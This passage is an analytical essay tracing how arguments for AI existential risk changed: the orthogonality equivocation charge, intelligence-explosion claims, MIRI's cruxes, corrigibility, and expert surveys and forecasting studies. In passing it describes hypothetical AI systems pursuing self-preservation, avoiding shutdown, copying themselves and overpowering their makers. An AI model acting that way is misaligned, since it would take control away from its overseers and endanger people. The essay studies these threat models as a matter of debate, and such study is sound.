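The most careful version of the charge came four years after the critics. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claimed to find an equivocation in the main argument for AI risk. They reconstructed the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
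3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They thought the first premise relies on "general" intelligence, the broad kind that people have. A system with general intelligence can step back from its task and consider it in a wider context, which is partly why it would be so hard to control. But the second premise, the orthogonality thesis, relies on "instrumental" intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a given end. A system that could step back from everything could also step back from its goal and ask whether the goal was worth pursuing.

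If "intelligence" means the instrumental kind throughout the argument, the orthogonality thesis is plausible, but loss of control is less clear. If it means the general kind throughout, loss of control is plausible but the orthogonality thesis is doubtful. If its meaning changes between the premises, both premises may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* doesn't reject the orthogonality thesis altogether, since it can hold on the instrumental reading.

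The best reply is to use "intelligence" throughout to mean skill at finding actions that achieve a goal, across a wide range of situations, including ones in which people are trying to stop you. By definition, a system far better than people at this would be hard to control. The definition does not restrict what the system's goal could be. Both premises then use the same sense of the word, which is roughly the one Bostrom and Omohundro used.

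Müller and Cannon could answer that such a broad skill must include the ability to reflect on one's goals. Perhaps it does, but reflecting on a goal doesn't necessarily lead to rejecting it. A machine that values only calculating digits of pi could consider whether the digits are worth having and, judging by that value, conclude that they are. MIRI similarly told Davis that a person can understand a stranger's motivations without acquiring them.

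People do revise their goals when they reflect, sometimes drastically, probably because we have many competing values and use some to criticise others. An AI trained on human examples might be more like us than like the pi machine. So Müller and Cannon raised an empirical question that the orthogonality thesis can't settle, even though they didn't show that the argument is invalid. The question is what a capable system would do with its ability to reflect.

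### From possible to probable

The word "might" causes more trouble than "intelligence". The orthogonality thesis is about what can happen. When Müller and Cannon presented their paper to LessWrong readers in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, they carefully worded the conclusion to say that a superintelligence might have a goal at odds with human existence. The two premises support no more than that, but many proponents believed something much stronger.

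*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to Stuart Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong seems to have meant that nearly all combinations of high intelligence and motivation are possible. But according to the post, his wording reads more naturally as saying that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any motivation. Armstrong then argued only against the extreme opposing view that every superintelligence people design would have one of a small set of goals. Refuting that view doesn't show that all goals are equally likely.

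The chance that a machine has a dangerous goal depends on how likely each goal is, as well as on how many possible goals are dangerous. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, of which only 10 are safe for people. If every goal is equally likely, the chance of a dangerous one is 99%. Now suppose that training makes each safe goal 1,000 times as likely as each dangerous one. The safe goals then have a combined weight of 10,000 and the dangerous ones 990, so the chance of a dangerous goal is 990/10,990, or about 9%, even though every goal is still possible.

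Ben Goertzel's *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015) made this criticism before any of the six critics published. It complained that proponents gave formal arguments that disaster was possible, then talked informally as though they had shown it was likely. Goertzel was an AI researcher who expected superintelligence sooner than most of his colleagues did. He agreed with Bostrom that it might follow quickly after human-level AI, so his objection can't have come from disbelief in the technology.

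He pointed out that classical physics allows your head to reassemble itself as a three-headed robot chicken that admires Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about it. He argued that future AI systems will not be random picks from all possible minds, because people will design, teach and use them. He had a similar objection to Bostrom's claim that a "broad spectrum" of agents would pursue survival and resources, since a broad spectrum could mean 90% of agents or 0.01%. He also noted that Bostrom titled a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" but, in his reading, answered only that nobody could rule doom out.

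This is a fair criticism of how people presented the argument, and it is the best evidence for the charge of equivocation. It doesn't show that the probability is low. Goertzel himself said that nobody knew enough to give even a rough figure, and his own expectation that machines would learn human values from contact with people had no more evidence for it in 2015.

### From seed AI to capability gain

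Yudkowsky's account of how machine intelligence would take off changed several times. Goertzel quotes the opening of an essay Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996, in which faster computers drive the takeoff. Computing speed doubles every two years, and once AIs do the research, it doubles every two years of their subjective time. The first doubling after AIs match humans takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The doublings add up to four years, at which point speed goes to infinity. Yudkowsky estimated that this could happen in 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner.

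By 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing that a "seed AI" that rewrites its own software would drive an intelligence explosion. By 2017, he was asking about capability gain in general. He treated self-improvement as only one factor and cited AlphaGo Zero as an example of a rapid gain without a seed AI.

Yudkowsky kept expecting very fast progress while his account of it changed, which looks bad. The 1996 version was fully replaced, since it depended on extending a hardware trend and he later repudiated parts of the essay. The move from seed AI to capability gain is closer to dropping an unnecessary part of the claim, because a machine that gains power quickly is dangerous whether or not it rewrites its own code. But the new claim is also much broader, and more kinds of event would confirm it, so a success like AlphaGo Zero should be weaker evidence for it than it would have been for the original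 theory.

Yudkowsky's attitude to the outcome also changed, which is harder to reconcile with the charge that he defended the same conclusion throughout. According to Goertzel, who knew him in the late 1990s, he seemed more excited than frightened at the time. He apparently hoped to solve the problem of making AI friendly himself, and became more pessimistic as he learned how difficult it was.

#### A second worry in 2013

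Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* shows one of these changes as it happened. It is a transcript of a meeting between Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI and three people who doubted their strategy: Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charity evaluator, and the machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei.

Yudkowsky worried about self-modification because every change a system makes to its own code could permanently distort its purpose. He then raised a separate problem, which he said probably needed "some kind of additional thesis". Once a system becomes superintelligent, it will operate in conditions that nobody could test beforehand. If you draw 1,000 balls from a barrel and none is faulty, you can trust that the next one has less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty. But this works only if you are still drawing from the same barrel, and a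 real-world trial after ten thousand successful trials in a simulation is a draw from a different one.

The argument about the change of conditions is a clear example of an addition. That change would be dangerous even if the machine never edited its own code, and Yudkowsky made the argument more than two years before Walsh's paper. So when he and others later relied less on self-modification, they were using a reason they already had.

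Steinhardt wasn't convinced that engineers had to build safety in from the beginning. In his view, the more technical research is done, the later they can add it. Yudkowsky thought it too optimistic to expect a technique that could turn an arbitrary powerful system into a friendly one, though he didn't claim to know that such a technique was impossible. Companies now routinely do something like this when they train a large model on text and then use feedback to shape how it behaves. The method works well enough for them to sell products, but it still fails often enough to cause incidents, and these results don't settle how it would affect a superintelligence.

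Amodei asked about neural networks. He saw how a vision system that nobody fully understood might mislead an AI that used it, but he doubted that such an AI would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that he would be basically happy to put a statistical learning module like that in a friendly AI. Amodei later co-wrote the 2016 paper about accidents involving cleaning robots and other AI systems. A sceptic of MIRI's approach therefore helped make a different argument for working on safety, so it would be unfair to say that MIRI changed its story.

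Slate Star Codex's *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* (30 October 2016) also considered whether neural networks affected the older argument. It appeared the day after Cegłowski told his audience in Zagreb that real AI didn't work as the superintelligence scenario required. One passage considers how brains evolved. Areas for perception and motivation are mixed together at every level, and the frontal lobe, which we associate with planning, probably developed from areas that fish used for perception. If that is right, we can't assume that systems built to recognise patterns will never become planners.

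### From humanity's wishes to limited tasks

The proposed remedy changed as well. In his talk, Cegłowski quoted Yudkowsky's description of "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. Cegłowski called it a design document and told his audience to write the code. In its reply, MIRI preferred giving an AI limited tasks to any plan that had to "solve ethics".

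Cegłowski was describing a real proposal, but MIRI had stopped recommending it as the first step before he gave his talk. In its reply to Davis, MIRI was already discussing shutdown buttons, other tripwires and "corrigibility", which means designing a system so that it accepts correction.

The proposal to give AI systems limited tasks affects the case for risk somewhat, though a new remedy doesn't necessarily do so. The fourth premise of the misaligned-optimizer argument is that people can't specify a goal that covers everything they care about. If a limited task is enough, they don't have to. The argument then needs a different premise, that developers won't choose limited tasks. Graves supplied one with his point that companies profit from systems that do more.

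This partly replaces a claim about philosophy with one about incentives. The new claim is reasonable and easier to check. But a danger people could avoid by building less ambitious machines is smaller than one they could avoid only by working out human values in full, and MIRI didn't say whether its estimate of the danger had fallen.

### MIRI's five cruxes

At the end of his reply to Cegłowski, Graves did something unusual in this debate. He listed the beliefs that would change his mind if he gave them up, which he called "cruxes". He said he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski's arguments if he stopped believing any of the following:

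1. Values and capability are independent, so an agent can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.
2. Other things being equal, more computational ability leads to more power.
3. A system can use extra computing ability to improve itself, and the gains can then feed on themselves, doubling in a matter of weeks rather than years.
4. Companies stand to profit a great deal from building agents that act on their own and push whatever objective people give them close to its maximum.
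5. Empathy, moral reasoning and restraint rely partly on special features of the human brain, so it would be easier to build a general problem solver without empathy than with it.

The first two claims are weak enough that most critics could accept them, though Cegłowski rejected the first. The fourth is about markets. The fifth is about how minds work, and the philosopher Peter Railton later gave a reason to doubt it, suggesting that moral learning may be entangled with learning other abilities.

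The third is by far the most demanding. Something that doubles every two weeks doubles 26 times in a year and grows about 67 million-fold, compared with twofold for something that doubles once a year. Graves also didn't say what would be doubling, which makes the growth rate difficult to check. He was careful to say that the loop "can" happen, not that it will.

This crux weakens the complaint that critics attacked the wrong argument. Walsh, Kelly and Chollet all denied that self-improvement would be so fast. Graves was replying to Cegłowski, but by his own account, being persuaded that they were right would have changed his view considerably. Dafoe and Russell hadn't mentioned any such condition two months earlier. A critic in 2017 who asked whether AI risk depended on a fast explosion would have got different answers from different proponents.

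Graves said his list wasn't exhaustive, and he was writing about his own beliefs, so it doesn't commit MIRI or anyone else. It is still the clearest statement from that time of what a proponent thought the case depended on, and we can compare later arguments with it.

### Keeping the worry without the jump

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had done mathematical work with MIRI, argued that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy completes a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing at about 19% a year, which is far slower than doubling every few weeks but still several times faster than the world economy grows now. His argument therefore gave little support to critics who expected nothing dramatic.

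Christiano still thought AI was dangerous. His *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes people gradually losing influence as AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones that matter, and as systems that seek influence spread through the economy. This scenario was new, but Christiano hadn't held Graves's third crux, so he didn't drop it. The case for AI risk can appear to have changed here because different people were making different arguments.

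Several people sympathetic to AI safety work also saw problems with the case for it. In 2019 Richard Ngo listed six separate arguments for working on AI safety, some of which don't depend on a misaligned superintelligence. The same year, in *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk*, Tom Sittler distinguished the older case, which relied on a sudden jump in capability, from newer ones that did not, and he wanted proponents to explain the newer ones properly. In a 2020 interview, Ben Garfinkel of Oxford said the classic arguments had received surprisingly little scrutiny. He doubted their picture of an AI's abilities leaping ahead while its goals remained badly specified, but he still thought the subject deserved more work.

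These are the most credible versions of the sceptics' charge, because the people making them did not want to dismiss AI risk. They rightly criticised some people for staying concerned after the published argument for AI risk had weakened, when it was often unclear what those people were relying on instead.

The fault is clearest in a dispute about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book says little about the intelligence explosion, which had once been central to Yudkowsky's case. Its claim that people will get only one attempt still seemed to her to require a sudden jump. Max Harms of MIRI replied that the argument doesn't depend on a rapid takeoff.

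Harms had some support in the record. Yudkowsky's 2013 point about untested conditions is a reason to expect only one attempt, even if AI improves slowly, because at some stage a system becomes able to defeat its makers for the first time. But slow progress makes that stage less abrupt. Developers could test systems that were almost as capable, so the untested conditions would be much more like the tested ones. Without the fast explosion, the argument is still valid but weaker. Anyone who had agreed with Graves in 2017 should therefore have become less worried, though Yudkowsky and Soares's title doesn't suggest that they had.

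By 2026 people were again discussing the intelligence explosion, and economists were trying to measure the feedback loop behind it. To be consistent, proponents who treat evidence of a fast loop as a reason for more alarm must treat evidence against it as a reason for less.

### Knowing and caring

The other major dispute is about whether AI would understand what people value. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett noted that language models such as GPT-4 could give sensible answers to ordinary moral questions. He argued that MIRI's researchers had expected it to be very hard to get a machine to do anything like this, and that they should admit that part of the problem was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI answered that they had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, and that the hard part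 was getting it to care about them.

MIRI's older writing supports that reply. Davis had argued that understanding ethics was one of the easier problems in AI, perhaps no harder than vision. He thought a master manipulator would need to understand morality, and he did not see why it would be hard to make it follow morality too. MIRI answered that an AI could understand morality without becoming moral. Someone in Loosemore's online argument had likewise summed up MIRI's position as the genie "KNOWS but doesn't CARE". To that extent, MIRI was correcting a misreading.

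However, MIRI had given Davis more than one reason. It said that people don't understand their own preferences well enough to translate them into code. They might like to hand the job to a superintelligence, but they could trust its answer only if they had already solved enough of the problem to make it trustworthy. MIRI expected AI to improve more slowly at ethics than at vision because researchers can easily see whether a vision program is improving, whereas people disagree about moral questions. It also thought that failures at ethics wouldn't necessarily make a system less powerful.

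GPT-4 weakened this second reason. Developers can now get fairly good judgments about whether people would approve of something from a model that isn't superintelligent, and use them to train other models. They no longer have to choose between writing human values in code and trusting a superintelligence. Such judgments can still fail in unfamiliar cases, or when a capable system searches for answers that the judge wrongly approves. But an obstacle that MIRI had presented was now smaller, and its researchers mostly responded by pointing to the obstacle that remained. Their response corrected Barnett on the main point, but he was right that they also owed him a concession.

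### Have the critics' claims stayed the same?

Critics equivocated too. Cegłowski said that nobody could define intelligence, but he relied on comparisons of intelligence in several of his objections. He described Hawking as having an "overpowering advantage in intelligence" over his cat, and called his own roommate the smartest person he had ever met. These examples count against the proponents' idea of intelligence only if we already know roughly what it means to be more intelligent. Kelly did much the same when he called "smarter than humans" meaningless and then predicted that no machine would be better than us at everything.

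Loosemore's opponents accused him of a related fault, the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a claim by redefining a word. If he defined superintelligence as something too smart to misread its goal, he would win by definition. He answered that the objection doesn't apply when there are independent reasons for drawing the line. Someone who denies that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg isn't redefining sea slugs, because sea slugs can't bite through bone. This defence is good in principle, but to use it he had to show that an AI which misreads its goal must also be incompetent at everything else. A machine that understands its makers perfectly but has a different goal wouldn't be incompetent.

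Brooks's 2014 post dealt only with intentionally evil machines. In his 2017 essay he still thought that hostile machines were a fantasy, but he also gave a reason for rejecting the prediction about misaligned values. He was just as dismissive in 2014, although his argument then did not answer Bostrom and so gave him little basis for his confidence about Bostrom's scenario.

Chollet also changed his reasons for expecting linear progress. In 2012 he relied on a simulation of discoveries running out, and in 2017 on the bottlenecks around a single brain. Neither argument depends on the other, so the second adds to the first. He also softened the title of his 2017 essay from "impossibility" to "implausibility", a small reduction in confidence.

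The test may be hardest for Walsh. One of his reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion was that deep learning had not helped to improve deep learning, and it since has. He had five other arguments, and diminishing returns is still strong, so he could reasonably keep his conclusion. But if critics who relied on that observation are just as confident now as they were in 2016, proponents can make the same complaint about them.

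## What did the two sides actually disagree about?

Surveys and interviews suggest that most machine learning researchers accepted that badly specified goals were a real problem, but disagreed with proponents mainly about how soon it would matter and whether it was worth working on yet. People who had studied the arguments closely disagreed most about how quickly machines would gain power over people and how much to trust reasoning that nobody could test. None of these studies surveyed or interviewed the six critics as a group, so the evidence comes from people with views similar to theirs.

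### Two versions of AI risk in one survey

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016, after Walsh presented his paper but before the other five critics published. Allan Dafoe, one of the five authors, replied to Etzioni a few months later.

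The survey is especially useful because Grace and colleagues asked about two versions of AI risk separately. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording. For the intelligence explosion, participants read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technical progress would speed up, including progress in AI, and that within five years this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster. They then estimated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

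For the misaligned-optimizer argument, they read the core of Russell's 2014 reply on Edge, including his points about badly specified goals and self-preservation, and said whether they thought it pointed at an important problem.

| Explosion argument: is it broadly correct? | Share | Russell's argument: is the problem important? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | Among the most important in the field | 5% |
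| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | Very important | 34% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | Moderately important | 31% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | Not important | 19% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | Not a real problem | 11% |

Only 29% thought the explosion argument was likely to be correct, but 70% thought Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance. The two scales are different, because people can think a problem is important without expecting it to happen, as they do when they insure a house against fire. The results still show that many researchers held one belief without the other. If 71% did not consider an explosion likely and 70% took Russell's problem seriously, at least 41% must have done both. (This assumes that similar people answered the two questions, which is reasonable because each participant got a random selection.)

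Chollet's 2017 essay cited a survey in which 29% of researchers called an intelligence explosion likely or highly likely. This was almost certainly the survey that Grace and colleagues had published six months earlier, because the top two answers to its explosion question match that figure. Only 232 people answered that question, so 29% is about 67 researchers. His essay was about the version of AI risk that fewer researchers accepted.

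However, the researchers gave proponents less support on what to do about the problem. Sixty-three percent said working on Russell's problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only 8% said it was more valuable. Dafoe and Russell wanted work to start long before superintelligence arrived, but most of these researchers evidently didn't see the urgency. Yet 47% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks in general, and only 11% wanted it to give less.

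Grace and colleagues found that the wording of questions could change the answers by decades. On average, participants gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the question was about automating every occupation, the figure was 122 years, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Respondents also had fewer citations and slightly shorter careers than non-respondents, although Grace and colleagues thought these differences were small. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broad contrast between the two arguments.

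### What changed after 2016?

AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey, ran it again in 2022 and 2023. Almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, calls answers about the explosion "remarkably stable since 2016". In all three rounds, the median participant gave the explosion argument about an even chance of being right, and a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after matching them. The median estimate for thirty years after rose from 50% to 60%.

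Over the same period, researchers moved forward the year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. So researchers can change their minds about when AI will match people without changing their minds about what happens next, which is further evidence that Etzioni's poll about dates could not settle the dispute over an explosion.

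The share of participants who called the problem in Russell's argument very important or among the most important in the field rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023. Most participants in 2023 also thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but they still did not generally think it was more valuable to work on.

*AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on LessWrong, called it crazy that so many people had chosen "very important" instead of the top category. One reader replied with the mathematician Richard Hamming's maxim that a problem isn't important, whatever its consequences, unless you have a reasonable way to attack it. This may explain why researchers could take Russell's problem seriously and still prefer to work on something else.

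Support for safety research also grew. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 wanted the field to give more priority to AI safety. But the survey's definition of safety included making AI systems more robust and trustworthy, which someone could support without worrying about superintelligence.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round of the survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial newspaper Portfolio, the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task had moved earlier again, to 2042. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, had risen from 5% to 10%.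 Portfolio doesn't give the answers to the explosion question or the question about Russell's argument. The response rate was only 10%, and the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less at conferences.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the survey itself, suggesting that the 2023 round may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that in 2023 it asked about extremely bad outcomes in four different ways and got a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is a good reply to the worry that one leading question produced the result, but it doesn't show that researchers can estimate such a probability accurately. Another survey of a similar group, in 2019, found a median of only 2%.

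### Did sceptics know the argument?

Proponents often suspected that their critics had never encountered the misaligned-optimizer argument. Severin Field tested this by surveying 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned participants were the least familiar with such ideas.

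This is the best evidence for ignorance, but it has limits. The 21% is about 23 people. Someone can also know the idea without knowing the term, which doesn't appear in the passage from Russell that Grace and colleagues used. Ignorance may make people less worried, but worried people also have more reason to read about the subject. Unfamiliarity also didn't prevent concern, since 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

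Field also found that the experts' opinions fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they can't. LeCun and Russell had disagreed in much the same way about whether engineers could keep correcting a machine's objective. Someone who sees AI as a tool might find instrumental convergence irrelevant even after hearing it explained.

According to AI Impacts, 74 of the researchers described in 2016 what they thought were other people's most important misunderstandings about AI. The most common answer, from 13 of them, was that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress. Seven mentioned the influence of fiction, and six said people expect AI to be human-like or sentient. So some researchers did think that alarm about AI came from films, but more blamed exaggerated ideas of what AI could do.

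If ignorance were the main explanation, sceptics and proponents should agree more after teaching each other their arguments. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity this century. The concerned participants were all experts on relevant subjects. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting world events. The sceptics spent an average of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31.

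By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither had moved much closer to the other's view. The median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.12%. Ignorance can't explain this gap, though it may explain why many AI researchers were unconcerned.

### Did they expect different speeds and abilities?

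In July 2017 the programmer Jeff Kaufman spent most of a month talking to researchers about superintelligence, to decide how much priority it deserved. In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), he wrote that he thought most machine learning researchers believed AGI was too far away for anyone to know what it would be like, or to make progress on its safety now. Others thought AGI might arrive soon and resemble current systems, so improving the alignment and transparency of those systems would help.

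In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017), Kaufman wrote that he had been wrong a week earlier when he guessed that researchers disagreed about whether people could usefully work on the risk because they had different estimates of how far off AGI was. By September, in *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), he was still undecided about how much priority AI risk should get. He had found that highly qualified researchers differed massively on core questions, including how capable machine learning systems already were.

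His project was informal, and he didn't count opinions or arguments. But the Forecasting Research Institute also found that the arrival of powerful AI wasn't the main disagreement. Its sceptics gave a median 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking, and the concerned participants gave 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen after that. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought that a dangerous machine would need physical abilities as well as mental ones, or that many tasks would still require people. They also thought it would be harder to kill everyone, and expected society to respond better to danger, than the concerned group did.

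80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) pointed out that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years. When the institute asked about that period, and counted disastrous falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Different expectations about speed therefore explain much of the gap at 2100, although the wider definition of disaster also brought the groups closer.

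#### Would evidence have brought them together?

The institute asked participants to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute estimated that answering this question would close the gap between the groups by only about 5%, or one percentage point out of twenty.

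An invented example shows why the effect is so small. Suppose a sceptic gives a 0.12% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance that evaluators will find such an AI by 2030. If they do, the sceptic will raise the estimate to 1%, and if they don't, the sceptic will lower it to 0.02%. A concerned participant thinks evaluators are 60% likely to find one, and so expects the sceptic's estimate to average 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.02%, or about 0.6%. This closes the gap by only about half a percentage point. Even if evaluators do find such an AI, the sceptic's estimate will rise about eightfold but still be far below 20%.

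The project was small, and the institute had chosen participants because they disagreed. Unlike Walsh, Brooks and Chollet, most of the sceptics were not AI researchers. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the version published in *Risk Analysis*, refers in its subtitle to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

Later forecasts give some reason to doubt the sceptics' expectations about speed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd scored predictions about what AI can do, so we can't infer from his results which group was right about danger.

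Evidence about an explosion has already made some proponents more worried. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR reported on 5 November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Several people sounded much more alarmed that autumn, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project. He said an intelligence explosion now seemed likely in 2027.

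Anthropic had removed the most important evidence from the published report to protect its research from competitors. A sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that too much was missing, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was very worried, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. The two sides can now agree on what would count as evidence about speed, which was much harder in 2017.

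### Did they trust long arguments differently?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were very useful for predicting the future, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would influence them.

Differences in how much people trust each step of an argument can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and someone estimates the chance of each one assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If each estimate is 72.5%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.725⁵, or about 20%. If each is 26%, the chance is about 0.12%. The two groups' median estimates of catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%, so a sceptic could reach the lower figure without being certain that any one step is false.

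This calculation can also mislead, because people who divide an event into many steps often forget that the later steps may be much more likely once the first few have happened. If several routes lead to the same disaster, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in just one route will also give too low a total. The sceptics' distrust of long arguments is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a particular probability.

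The two groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics began from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, so sudden human extinction seemed very unlikely to them. The concerned participants began from the fact that other species have often died out after people arrived, and they saw much more capable machines as a similar threat. The participants had to decide which precedent fitted AI better, and events before 2030 were unlikely to settle that.

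This explanation fits the 2017 debate well. Kelly wanted evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially, and Cegłowski complained that nobody could test the argument by experiment. Graves's list of cruxes at MIRI also included claims about minds and markets that were hard to check at the time. But the evidence for the explanation comes mainly from one study of 22 people, and it describes a difference between groups, so we can't tell how much a general distrust of theory affected each person's estimate.

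### Was AI risk competing with present harms?

Some critics thought talk about superintelligence drew attention away from harms already happening. Cegłowski, for example, wanted technologists to think about how machine learning and mass surveillance gave some people power over others.

Researchers do worry more about other dangers. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 83% of researchers thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. 77% said the same about the manipulation of public opinion, but only 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question.

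These figures help explain why many researchers didn't work on the problem or talk about it much. They don't show that worrying about present harms makes anyone less worried about future ones. In the same 2024 round, 72% of researchers wanted more research on AI safety, and 46% is still a large share. The 3% figure is low partly because each person could name only one main concern, so it leaves out anyone who ranked existential risk second.

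Competition for attention explains even less of the gap in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. Its participants estimated probabilities, and giving a catastrophe a 20% chance doesn't require lowering the estimate for any other harm. The sceptics had also spent more than twice as many hours on the question as the worried participants.
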